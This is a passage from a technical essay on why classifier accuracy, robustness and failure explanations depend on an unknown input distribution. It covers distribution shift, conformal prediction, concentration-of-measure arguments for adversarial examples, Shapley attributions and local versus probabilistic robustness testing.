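The line predicts which model will be more accurate, but calculating the error rate requires knowing *a* and *b*. Suppose *b* is 0 and two models have old accuracies of 95% and 99%. With *a* = 0.7, their new accuracies are about 87.5% and 94.8%. With *a* = 0.5, they are about 79% and 88%. The second model is more accurate in both cases, but its error rate rises from 1% to about 5% when *a* = 0.7 and about 12% when *a* = 0.5. Estimating *a* and *b* requires testing several models on new labelled inputs, and an engineer who has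 those labels can test the chosen model on them directly.

Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on data with bell-shaped distributions. In their model, the shift moves the classes in a random direction that is independent of the classifiers. With very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one direction that matters to a given linear classifier. The random part of the shift therefore has little effect, and the rest affects all the classifiers in a regular way. This regularity can disappear if an attacker who knows the classifiers chooses the direction.

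The linear relationship can also weaken without an attacker. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across neighbouring pixels in the same way as the pictures themselves. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others, and R² was only 0.54 even among the models without that pretraining. An engineer would need to know a lot about a shift to predict whether the relationship will hold.

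### Equal scores, different behaviour

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' study involved models that detect tumours in tissue images. They trained the models on images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals, accuracy on the new images ranged from about 50%, which is what guessing between the two possible answers would achieve, to 95%.

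The training and test data do not determine which rule a model learns, because several rules do equally well on them. Researchers call this underspecification. For example, a model that detects disease in images of stained cells might use the shape of the cells or the colour of the stain. As long as colour and disease go together in the test images, both rules get the same score, and a larger test set from the same hospitals would not distinguish them.

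The variation in the tissue results remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs, so it is not just due to chance in a single training run. Training on ImageNet first did not make the old scores more informative. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

Comparing models would at least have revealed that one of them makes many errors on the new images. A model with 95% accuracy and one with 50% must disagree on at least 45% of the images, and anyone can count those disagreements without labels. The count doesn't show which model is more accurate, however. The comparison also requires that both models have been trained, and a hospital that buys one may never see the other.

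### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An operator could also use out-of-distribution detection, which tries to identify inputs that do not come from the old distribution, and send those inputs to a person. This is a different task from flagging errors, because a model may be right about an unfamiliar picture and wrong about a familiar one.

If the old and new distributions overlap, no detector can fully separate them. In the earlier example, hard pictures make up 1% of a dataset and 10% of the inputs in use. If the two distributions are otherwise alike, the total variation distance between them is 0.09, so a detector that wrongly flags 5% of old pictures can flag at most 14% of new ones. Yet the model's error rate in use is about four times its rate on the dataset. A test on a whole batch can do much better at showing that the mix has changed, since a thousand pictures would contain about 100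 hard ones instead of ten, but it would not identify which pictures were new.

A detector can learn to identify new inputs if the distributions of old and new inputs do not overlap and the possible inputs are few enough to appear in the training data. It flags everything it has not seen before, so it catches every new input, and its false alarm rate is the total probability of old inputs missing from the training data. Good's method estimates this probability, which approaches zero as the training data grows.

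A rule that flags every input it hasn't seen before would flag practically every photograph, because almost every picture is unique. A useful detector has to accept some new pictures, usually because they resemble familiar ones. But unless it accepts only old inputs, a new distribution could consist entirely of inputs it accepts and escape detection. To guarantee detection, an engineer has to rule out such distributions in advance, for example by assuming that new inputs always differ from old ones by a certain amount. This assumption again restricts which inputs are possible.

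### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, rather than a single label with a confidence score. This guarantee doesn't require a list of possible inputs, a known distribution or even a good model.

Suppose an operator has 99 labelled pictures that were not used in training, and scores each one by how badly its correct label fits the model's output. For a new picture, the operator makes a set of every label whose score is no higher than the 95th smallest of those 99 scores. If every ordering of the 100 pictures is equally likely and no scores tie, the score of the new picture's correct label is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct label if that rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95%.

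Statisticians call data exchangeable if every order is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are pictures picked at random from a finite pool. A picture from January may not be exchangeable with the 99 labelled ones if those come from July. Its score may tend to be higher than theirs, in which case its rank is no longer equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100.

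The guarantee also holds on average across inputs, not for each kind of input. Suppose the sets contain the correct label for 99% of easy pictures and 59% of hard ones. If a tenth of the pictures are hard, the average is 95%. If half are hard in winter, the average falls to 79%, even though the model and the two kinds of picture are the same.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) applies the idea to choosing which of a model's labels people can accept without checking. With a target of 5% wrong labels among those accepted, its method achieved 5.00% on ImageNet. The labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same large collection, so exchangeability is a reasonable assumption. The paper offers no guarantee under distribution shift. In a test with increasingly altered brightness, the share of wrong labels changed relatively little, but the method became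 less able to identify labels it could accept. The result is encouraging for changes in brightness, but the tissue images show that a model may behave very differently on images from a new hospital.

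## Why are failures hard to explain without an input distribution?

Suppose the operator of the street camera in Berlin does get labels and can see which pictures the model got wrong. The operator may want to know why tiny alterations can fool a model, why it failed on one picture, or why it does worse in January than in July. Researchers have methods for answering each question, but all of them compare the inputs that arrived with others that could have arrived, so the answer depends on which inputs they use for comparison and how much weight they give each one.

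### Why almost every input can be close to an error

One explanation of adversarial examples relies on concentration of measure, a property of some probability distributions in high-dimensional spaces. Under such a distribution, any set with substantial probability lies close to almost every point. If a model's errors form such a set, nearly every input has an error nearby, regardless of how the model was built or trained.

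Suppose an input is a row of 10,000 fair coin flips, and a model errs whenever at least 5,116 of them are heads, which happens in about 1% of rows. The standard deviation of the number of heads is 50, so about 99% of rows have at least 4,883 heads. An attacker can therefore cause an error in about 99% of rows by turning over at most 233 coins, or 2.3% of the row. With 100 coins and the same error rate, the attacker would need to turn over about 23% of them. The share is smaller for longer rows because the standard deviation of the number of heads grows only with the square root of the number of coins.

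The result does not depend on this particular set of errors. A bound by the mathematician Michel Talagrand covers any set of errors *E* and any input made of *n* independent parts. If μ(*E*) is the probability of an error, and *E_b* contains every input that *b* or fewer changes can turn into an error, then

$$\mu(E_b)\ge 1-\frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu(E)}$$

For 10,000 parts and an error rate of 1%, 304 changes are enough to reach an error from at least 99% of inputs.

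*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) proves a theorem that holds for any distribution and any measure of distance, under some technical conditions. The theorem uses a concentration function α, where α(*b*) is the highest probability that a random input is further than *b* from a set, over all sets that have at least half of the probability.

The theorem shows that if a model's error rate is greater than α(*b*₁), more than half of all inputs lie within *b*₁ of an error. If α(*b*₂) is also no more than γ, at least 1 − γ of all inputs lie within *b*₁ + *b*₂ of an error. In the coin example, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are both about 116 coins.

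To prove the first part, suppose that at least half of the probability belonged to inputs further than *b*₁ from every error. Then all but α(*b*₁) of the probability would lie within *b*₁ of those inputs. The errors have more probability than α(*b*₁), so at least one error would lie within *b*₁ of those inputs, which is a contradiction. The second part follows from applying the definition of α again, this time to the inputs within *b*₁ of an error.

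This argument depends on the distribution. If we replace the 10,000 coins with 10,000 copies of a single coin that lands heads 1% of the time, the model still errs on 1% of rows, but every other row is all tails and needs 5,116 changes to become an error. The number of dimensions, the rule for errors and the error rate are unchanged, but each coin now lands heads much less often and all the coins in a row match. Talagrand's bound allows any chance of heads but requires the coins to be independent, so it doesn't apply when they all match.

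Photographs lie between these extremes, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar but not identical. Mahloujifar and colleagues suspect that most natural spaces are concentrated, but they leave the question open for images.

### Pictures from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid this question by assuming that pictures come from a generative model. This is a program that turns *d* random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into a picture. They also assume that it is smooth, meaning that a small change to the random numbers changes the picture only a little. In the simplest case, the picture changes by at most *L* times as much as the numbers. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the share that a change of size η or less can move to another label is at least

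$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

For η = 2*L*, the share is at least 83%. We measure a picture's size as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. After rescaling, the average size is at least √(*d* − 1). With *L* = 1, a change of η = 2 is therefore at most about 20% of the average size for *d* = 100, and 2% for *d* = 10,000.

The result covers any classifier, including a person who sorts the pictures by eye. So either small changes should fool people too, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with many random inputs. Fawzi and colleagues state both possibilities, and the theorem doesn't show which is correct.

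They also calculated the limit for a generator trained on CIFAR-10. For a quarter of the generated pictures, a change of at most 10% of the picture's size must be enough to alter any classifier's label. A network trained to resist attacks was fooled by a change of only 0.2%, or 0.8% if the altered picture also had to come from the generator. The limit is 12 to 50 times the change that fooled the network, so it explains only a small part of the weakness.

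Fawzi and colleagues extend the theorem to real images within an average distance δ of the generated ones by adding δ to the limit on the average change needed. To justify a value for δ, an engineer would again need knowledge of the real distribution.

### Measuring concentration

A more direct approach is to estimate concentration from a dataset. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for a set of pictures about as probable as an actual model's errors, but with the fewest other pictures nearby. Errors in that set would be the hardest for an attacker to reach. If even that set had many pictures nearby, adversarial examples would be unavoidable at that error rate.

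For changes limited pixel by pixel, the researchers grouped similar pictures, drew boxes around the densest groups and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. For changes limited by their total size, they built the set of errors from balls centred on training pictures. They compared the results with published models trained or designed to withstand attacks.

| Dataset and allowed change | Errors without an attack, model | Errors under attack, model | Errors without an attack, best set found | Errors under attack, best set found |
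|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each pixel by up to 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, total size up to 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

In the first row, concentration could explain most of the model's errors under attack, but in the other two rows it leaves many unexplained. Apart from sampling error, a better search could only leave more unexplained, because it would find a set that is harder to reach. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses a different family of sets and reports significantly better estimates on typical image benchmarks.

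Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for a set of errors, not for a classifier that makes them, so the gap does not show that anyone can train a better model. Models have come closer to the estimate since then. The robust models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares on CIFAR-10 classify 27% to 64% of pictures correctly under attacks of the same size, while the estimated limit corresponds to about 71%. The comparison is rough because these models have different error rates on unaltered pictures.

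These estimates also assume that the pictures are drawn independently from the distribution of interest. The limit could be different if the pictures were selected by another rule, just as accuracy was different on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. A measurement on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't establish a limit for the street camera.

### The same pictures at higher resolution

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) examines a related theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that applies even to perfect classifiers. The theorem assumes that no small region contains too much of any class's probability.

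To test this assumption, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew a box around the pictures of each class and calculated its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box takes up about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the space of all pixel values. At 96 by 96 pixels, the share falls to roughly 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰. With such volumes, the theorem's guaranteed probability of an adversarial example drops below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The volumes are only rough estimates of how much space a class takes up, because most of the pictures in each box were altered copies of a few hundred originals.

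A class with a small volume can still be vulnerable to attack, because it might lie close to other classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore attacked 192 trained networks, using the same pictures at four resolutions. Attacks generally became easier as resolution increased. They had trained one of the networks to resist attacks on the seed photographs. As resolution increased, the typical change per colour value needed to fool that network on 90% of the pictures fell from about 4 brightness levels out of 255 to about 1.7. They leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

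Concentration therefore explains adversarial examples when we know the distribution and it is concentrated at the distance an attacker can use. It may explain some adversarial examples for real photographs, but nobody has shown that it makes them unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an earlier theorem on points spread evenly over a sphere, a distribution that real images do not follow.

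### Why did the model fail on this picture?

A common way to explain a single output is to divide credit for it among the input's features, such as pixels or sensor readings. Many methods use a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. The rule adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change in output that adding it causes.

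A model usually can't run on half an input, so someone has to fill in the features that have not joined yet. The usual solution is to average the model's output over many possible values for them, drawn from a background distribution. Let *v*(*S*) be this average when only the features in the set *S* have their actual values. With two features, the credit for feature 1 is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]$$

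Suppose a model outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both equal 1 in the input we want to explain. The average output is 1/2 when neither feature is known, and 1 once feature 1 is known to be 1.

If the coins are independent, knowing feature 2 leaves the average at 1/2. Feature 1 then gets ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = 1/2, and feature 2 gets 0. If the coins always agree, knowing that feature 2 is 1 means feature 1 is also 1, so the average rises to 1. Each feature then gets ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4.

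| How often the features agree | Credit for feature 1 | Credit for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model and the input are the same in every row, and every calculation is correct. Feature 2, which the model never uses, gets credit because it carries information about feature 1.

An engineer who finds this misleading can fill in each missing feature independently of the known ones. Feature 1 then gets 1/2 and feature 2 gets 0, however often they agree. But if the features always agree in use, this method runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as feature 1 = 0 with feature 2 = 1. For photographs, it can combine half of one picture with half of another, and the model may behave strangely on the combined image.

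The two methods measure different things. Suppose a second model outputs feature 2 and ignores feature 1. As long as the features always agree, nobody can tell the two models apart by watching them in use. Filling in the features separately gives all the credit to feature 1 for the first model and to feature 2 for the second, which matches their code. The method that respects the agreement gives 1/4 to each feature for both models, which correctly describes what an observer could learn from their inputs and outputs.

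Filling in features separately still requires a background distribution. If feature 1 equals 1 in 99% of inputs, its credit falls from 0.5 to 0.01, because the output of 1 is no longer unusual. Some engineers instead use a single reference image, such as an all-black one. The black fur of a dog would get no credit for the label "dog", because replacing a black pixel with a black pixel changes nothing.

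An engineer can choose the background to suit a question, such as why a January picture got a different label from most July pictures, and the credits are then meaningful for that comparison. However, the method that accounts for the links between features requires a probability distribution over the rest of a photograph, given some of its pixels. A log contains hardly any other photographs with exactly those pixels, so the engineer has to rely on a model of that distribution.

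### Why did accuracy fall?

A fall in accuracy may have several causes at once, such as a different mix of animals and a dirty lens. *"Why did the Model Fail?"* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley's rule to divide the total change in performance among the parts of the distribution that may have changed. These parts are the players, and the value of a group of them is the change in performance when only that group changes. The paper estimates this value by reweighting the data.

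The crude classifier that answers "dog" for every outdoor picture shows what this requires. Suppose someone has now labelled the 100 new pictures and the second explanation in the earlier table is correct. More of the animals are dogs, and the error rate has risen from 28% to 34%.

We can divide this change into parts by starting with the animals and asking where each kind is, or by starting with the places and asking which animals are in them.

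| Division | Part that may have changed | Contribution to the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Animals first | Share of dogs (60% to 80%) | +6 points |
| Animals first | Where cats and dogs are (no change) | 0 points |
| Places first | Share of outdoor pictures (40% to 50%) | −4.5 points |
| Places first | Share of dogs in each place (40% to 64% indoors, 90% to 96% outdoors) | +10.5 points |

For the second division, the error rate would fall from 28% to 25% if only the share of outdoor pictures changed, and rise to 40% if only the share of dogs in each place changed. With both changes, it is 34%. The outdoor share therefore contributes −3 points if it changes first and −6 if it changes second, an average of −4.5.

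Both divisions add up to six points and use the same labelled pictures. From the first, the operator would conclude that there are simply more dogs. From the second, the operator would conclude that more outdoor pictures helped the model, while something about each place made it worse. More data from the same two periods could not settle which is right, because the choice depends on a causal claim, such as that the number of dogs changed while the habits of dogs and cats did not.

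Zhang and colleagues do this with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. That may be feasible for hospital records with a few dozen named variables, but for photographs, someone first has to decide which variables describe a picture. Reweighting also fails for kinds of scenes absent from the old data.

### Groups of similar errors

Other methods look for patterns without naming variables in advance. A program represents each labelled picture as a list of numbers, often taken from an existing model, and groups pictures with similar lists. It reports the groups where the classifier makes unusually many errors, and a person tries to work out what the pictures in each group have in common.

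Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 10,000 test pictures wrong, and 60 of those 200 show dogs in snow. If the test set contains only 80 pictures of dogs in snow, the error rate on them is 75%, and snow is probably a real problem. If it contains 3,000, the error rate on them is 2%, the same as in the whole set. The errors alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, because the error rate also depends on how many of the snow pictures the classifier got right.

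Even if a model really does fail more often on some group of inputs, we can't tell how much of its overall failure in use that group explains without knowing how common the group is. If a model misclassifies 75% of pictures of dogs in snow, those pictures add 0.075 percentage points to its failure probability when they make up 0.1% of all pictures, and 15 points when they make up 20%. If the test set has no pictures with snow, we wouldn't find the group.

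Searching through many groups also produces false discoveries. If a program sorts 10,000 pictures into 1,000 groups of ten, and every picture has the same 2% chance of an error, about 16 groups will have an error rate of 20% or more by chance. The engineer can check a suspicious group by collecting new pictures of the same kind. This doesn't require the whole input distribution, so error groups are a practical way to find faults. But the engineer still has to decide which dogs, what kind of snow and what light to include.

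### Judging how the model decides

Goldman and Tsotsos advise examining how a model decides rather than relying on its accuracy. They distinguish trust in the model's decision process from trust in how people tested the model. A model that recognises bananas by their yellow colour and curved shape may deserve trust in its process, but one that recognises ships by the water around them does not, even if it gets every test picture right. Goldman and Tsotsos add that this judgement is subjective, because people differ about what counts as a reasonable process.

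The model that outputs feature 1 and the model that outputs feature 2 get the same score on every test as long as the features agree, but anyone who reads their code can tell which one will fail if feature 1 becomes unreliable. For a short program, reading the code can show how it behaves on every input.

A large neural network has no comparably readable code. An explanation such as "it recognises ships by their hulls" summarises the effect of millions of numbers, and someone has to check it. One way is to remove the water from some pictures and see whether the label changes, which requires choosing the pictures. By the rule of three, showing that the explanation is wrong for less than one picture in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random pictures from the input distribution with no mismatches. Testing the model directly would take just as many.

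Goldman and Tsotsos raise this problem when they discuss accelerated testing, a hardware engineering method in which engineers put a product under increasing stress until it breaks. The method works only if the engineers understand why the product fails. Goldman and Tsotsos ask how anyone could learn this about a neural network without testing it, and note that biased tests may uncover a biased set of errors. For example, tests on well-lit pictures of animals would not reveal a weakness on dark ones. The same problem applies equally to their own recommendation.

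They are also sceptical of measuring how many of the network's artificial neurons a test set activates. In preliminary experiments that they cite, this coverage did not correlate significantly with a model's performance or its robustness to attacks. High coverage may simply mean that the test set has the same biases as the training data.

Finding a bad decision process is easier than confirming a good one. If a detector reports a ship in several pictures of empty water, it has a fault, wherever those pictures came from. But even a complete and correct account of the process would only identify the pictures on which the detector fails, not how often they occur. That frequency depends on where the detector is used, so the same detector would have one failure probability at a harbour and another at a shipyard where most of the ships are on land.

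## Does testing small changes around known examples avoid the problem?

An engineer can define the set of slightly altered versions of one picture, even though nobody can define the set of all pictures a street camera might take. The engineer chooses a labelled photograph, a way to measure change and a maximum distance. The neighbourhood is then every pixel array within that distance of the photograph, and a short program can check membership or draw samples. If the maximum is small enough, the original label usually stays correct for the whole neighbourhood. The engineer then has a set of inputs with correct answers and only has to add probability weights. This is why so much robustness research, including the verification methods that Goodfellow and Papernot reviewed, focuses on small changes to known inputs.

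### Two guarantees

A model *f* is locally robust at a picture *x*₀ if

$$f(x)=f(x_0)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x-x_0\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the radius of the neighbourhood, which researchers call a ball whatever its shape. The distance may be the largest change to any single colour value, or the total size of the change. A proof of local robustness covers every change in the ball, including the one an attacker would choose. One counterexample disproves local robustness, but a failed attack doesn't prove it, because a better attack might succeed.

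Probabilistic robustness replaces "every" with a share:

$$PR(x_0)=\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[f(x_0+\delta)=f(x_0)\big]$$

The change δ is drawn at random from the distribution ω within the ball. A value of 0.999 means that one random change in 1,000 alters the label. It doesn't measure how easily an attacker could find such a change.

### Estimating a rare failure with RoMA

Counting failures directly takes many runs. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 random changes per picture to show that fewer than one in 10,000 alters the label, or 300 million runs for a test set of 10,000 pictures. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) proposes measuring how close the model comes to failing, which takes fewer runs.

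The tester makes 1,000 randomly changed copies of a picture, runs the model on each, and records the model's highest confidence in any label other than the original. A run counts as a failure only if this confidence exceeds a threshold such as 60%, because a system could warn its operator about less confident answers.

A statistical test then checks whether the 1,000 confidences fit a bell curve. If they don't, a standard formula called the Box-Cox transformation stretches the scale, and the test runs again. If the fit is still poor, RoMA gives no answer. Otherwise, the area under the curve beyond the threshold is the estimated failure probability. In one example, the confidences average 49.9% with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The 60% threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so the estimated failure probability is roughly 4%.

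Levy and Katz applied this to a network trained on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.04 to each colour value. Analysing all 10,000 test pictures took 37 minutes. The average failure probability ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats, so the overall figure depends on how often each kind of picture occurs. The failure probability also varied a lot between cat pictures, with a standard deviation of nearly nine percentage points.

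These averages exclude about 950 pictures for which RoMA gave no answer. Fewer than 13% of the pictures fitted a bell curve without the transformation. RoMA needs fewer runs because it assumes that the curve still holds far beyond the largest of the 1,000 values, where a very rare failure would be. A good fit to those values doesn't show that this assumption is right.

### A boundary that random changes miss

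Local and probabilistic robustness can lead to opposite conclusions even for a very simple model. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold, so the boundary between its two labels is flat.

Suppose the total size of a change can be at most *r*, and the boundary is *r*/2 away from the picture. An attacker who moves the picture straight towards the boundary crosses it with half the allowed change, so the classifier is not locally robust.

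A random change of full size *r* spreads over all 150,528 directions. The squares of its components add up to *r*², and no direction is special, so the average square in any one direction is *r*²/150,528. The component towards the boundary therefore has a standard deviation of *r*/√150,528, or about *r*/388. To cross the boundary, it has to be at least this many standard deviations above its average of zero:

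$$\frac{r/2}{r/\sqrt{150{,}528}}=\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{2}\approx 194$$

The probability that a random change crosses the boundary is below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, so no feasible number of samples would find a failure. If the picture had only two numbers instead of 150,528, a third of random changes would cross the boundary. With all 150,528, a random change would have to be about 97 times as large as *r* to cross it even 2% of the time.

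The sampling result is correct for this kind of random change. But suppose the direction towards the boundary is overall brightness. Random static hardly affects overall brightness, because the brighter and darker values cancel out, whereas a passing cloud darkens the whole picture. If changes in the light are equally likely to have any size from a darkening of *r* to a brightening of *r*, a quarter of them cross the boundary. The failure probability has then risen from practically zero to 25%, although the picture, classifier and ball are the same.

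### One network, several scores

Trained neural networks show the same disagreement. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the colour values of CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the share of altered pictures that two networks still classified correctly, counting only pictures they had got right before the change.

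| Changes within the same ball | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Bell-curve noise | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Distribution learned to cause errors | 76.3% | 86.8% |
| Strongest attack | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ResNet-18 is more robust than the other network under ordinary noise but less robust under the learned distribution, so an engineer choosing between them would need to know which changes occur in use.

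Wang and colleagues argue that assessors rarely know this distribution, so their method searches a set of distributions for the one with the lowest probabilistic robustness. In the third row, each distribution is a mixture of seven bell curves. They prove that if the set contains every possible distribution, the lowest score equals the score under a perfect attack, because some distributions always produce the attacker's change. The result therefore depends on which distributions the engineer allows.

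The search may also miss the minimum. When the distribution could depend only on the picture's label, the search found a score of 64.9% for ResNet-18. When it could also depend on the picture itself, the search found 76.3%. This added flexibility should allow a score at least as low, so the second search evidently missed the worst distribution. Its 76.3% is a more conservative estimate than 97.2%, but it is not a guaranteed minimum.

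### Does training against attacks help with noise?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare 229 models trained in 13 ways. They find that adversarial training, in which a model learns from pictures altered by an attack, usually improves robustness to both attacks and pixel noise. Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 include these:

| Training | Accuracy without changes | Correct after noise up to 0.03 | Correct after noise up to 0.12 | Correct under attack |
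|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that separate training methods for probabilistic robustness may have little practical use, since adversarial training already improves it so much. However, their noise scores cover only pictures that the model got right before noise was added. Multiplying these scores by the model's accuracy on unchanged pictures gives the share of all pictures that it gets right both before and after the noise. By this measure, standard training does better with noise up to 0.03 (92.6% against 83.5%) and adversarial training does better with noise up to 0.12 (79.5% against 44.6%), so the better model depends on how noisy the camera is.

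The benefit may not extend to other kinds of change. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) tests rotation, blur and colour shifts, which can alter many pixels by a large amount without changing what a person sees in the picture. Its program keeps sampling random changes until it can decide, with a chosen level of confidence, whether they alter the model's label for a picture less than 5% of the time. If so, it certifies the picture.

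There is no neutral way to choose the shape and size of the neighbourhood around a known example, because nobody can say how many degrees of rotation equal 16 levels of brightness. Results also vary widely with the type of change tested. At 99.99% confidence, a network with standard training passed for 96.4% of pictures under changes in colour saturation, 32.0% under rotations of up to 35 degrees either way, and 3.4% under blur. A network trained against pixel attacks did better under blur, at 18.8%, but worse under rotation, at 15.4%.

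PRoA counts results directly instead of relying on a bell curve as RoMA does, but it needs many samples to estimate small failure probabilities. After 10,000 samples, its margin of error is still about three percentage points. That margin can be small enough to check a 5% failure limit, but not a limit of one in 10,000.

### Which pictures go in the centre?

A local score describes the surroundings of one picture. To get a score for a whole system, someone has to average over pictures. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, gives the formula:

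$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\big[PR(X)\big]$$

Assessing robustness beyond a few chosen examples requires the input distribution *D*, whose weights are missing. Some researchers approximate them with an operational profile, while others stay with a fixed dataset. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper limit on a network's mean squared error under noise, but the limit applies to a given dataset.

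Most new photographs are also outside the balls around old ones. If a black dog moves a few centimetres in front of a white wall, some pixels change from black to white, which is far more than 16 levels. A ball of that radius contains at most 33 of the 256 options for each colour value, so for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels it contains at most about 10⁻¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ of all pixel arrays. A million such balls would hardly change that exponent.

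Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that certifying robustness is futile. Any classifier that gives at least two labels to continuous inputs has a boundary where the label changes. At that boundary, an arbitrarily small change to the input can alter the label, so no such classifier is locally robust everywhere.

They illustrate this with a classifier that takes a single number as input and switches from label 0 to label 1 at about 0.6946. At the training example 0.7, the label stays the same under any change smaller than about 0.0054. At the switching point, even an arbitrarily small change can flip the label, so testing the training examples doesn't establish robustness for all inputs.

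This argument is correct, but no useful classifier could meet its standard. A more practical question is how often inputs fall near the boundary, and answering it again requires an input distribution. For example, about 2% of inputs are within 0.01 of the switching point if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but none are if they are all close to 0.3 or 1.

Izza and Marques-Silva also object to inferring the distribution from known examples. They argue that this can cause errors because the examples are a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, and that an input with low probability can still occur. The small fraction would not matter if the examples were a random sample of future inputs, but the examples in image datasets usually aren't.

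Levy and Katz defend random testing on the grounds that widely used systems, such as those in aircraft, run for long periods and are more likely to encounter a scratched lens or a communication fault than an input crafted by an attacker. This is a good reason to measure how often random changes cause errors, as long as nobody is likely to attack the system. But it doesn't show that uniform noise resembles a scratch, which changes only a line of neighbouring pixels, or establish which images should be used for the test.

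### When the measurement error is known

Local testing works best when a model has few input variables and someone has measured how uncertain they are. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) study a network that uses ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is below 10 kilometres. Their data include ten alternative estimates of the weather at each time, which show how uncertain each variable is and whether errors in different variables tend to occur together.

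For each prediction, Scher and Trügler fit a bell-shaped distribution to the uncertainty in the weather measurements. They then draw random versions of the weather from this distribution and count how often the prediction changes. Many predictions almost never changed, and none changed more than half the time. A forecaster could use this method to identify the predictions that measurement errors might overturn, although a stable prediction can still be wrong.

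The distance to the nearest error does not determine how often the prediction changes. Suppose two variables have independent noise, and a boundary is one standard deviation away in the first variable. The prediction changes about 16% of the time. Adding a second boundary, at right angles to the first and one standard deviation away in the second variable, raises this to about 29%, even though the distance to the nearest error stays the same.

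In *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, Schweimer and Scher (2022) calculate the same measure for decision trees without sampling. Decision trees classify inputs by comparing variables with fixed cut-offs, which divide the possible inputs into boxes. The method adds up the probabilities of all the boxes that have the same label as the original input. They describe using it where the uncertainty is at least approximately known, such as for temperature sensors with measurement noise.

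Scher and Trügler expect their sampling method to fail for inputs with many dimensions, because exploring the whole region around a point would take too many samples. They are right about finding every failure, but the rule of three works as well for photographs as for ten weather variables.

For photographs, specifying the distribution is the greater obstacle. A bell-shaped distribution over ten variables needs 55 numbers to describe how the errors vary, separately and together, and even these are hard to estimate from ten alternatives. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, it would need about 11 billion. A manufacturer can measure the electronic noise in a camera's sensor, but that doesn't describe rain on the lens or a dog's movement.

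### Changing a sentence

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. The simplest substitute is a limit on spelling changes. The message "Where is my parcel?" has 15 letters, and replacing one of them with any of the other 25 gives 375 versions. A tester can run a delivery company's chatbot on all of them. Replacing exactly two letters gives 65,625.

The set of messages that differ from a known example by one letter is well defined, but its members don't all have the same meaning. "I am now home" and "I am not home" differ by one letter, and a chatbot arranging a delivery should respond to them differently. If it treated all messages within one letter as equivalent, it would pass a test of local robustness but send the driver to an empty house. The probability of each typing error is also uncertain. People hit neighbouring keys by mistake more often than distant ones,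 so giving every version equal weight would not match real typing.

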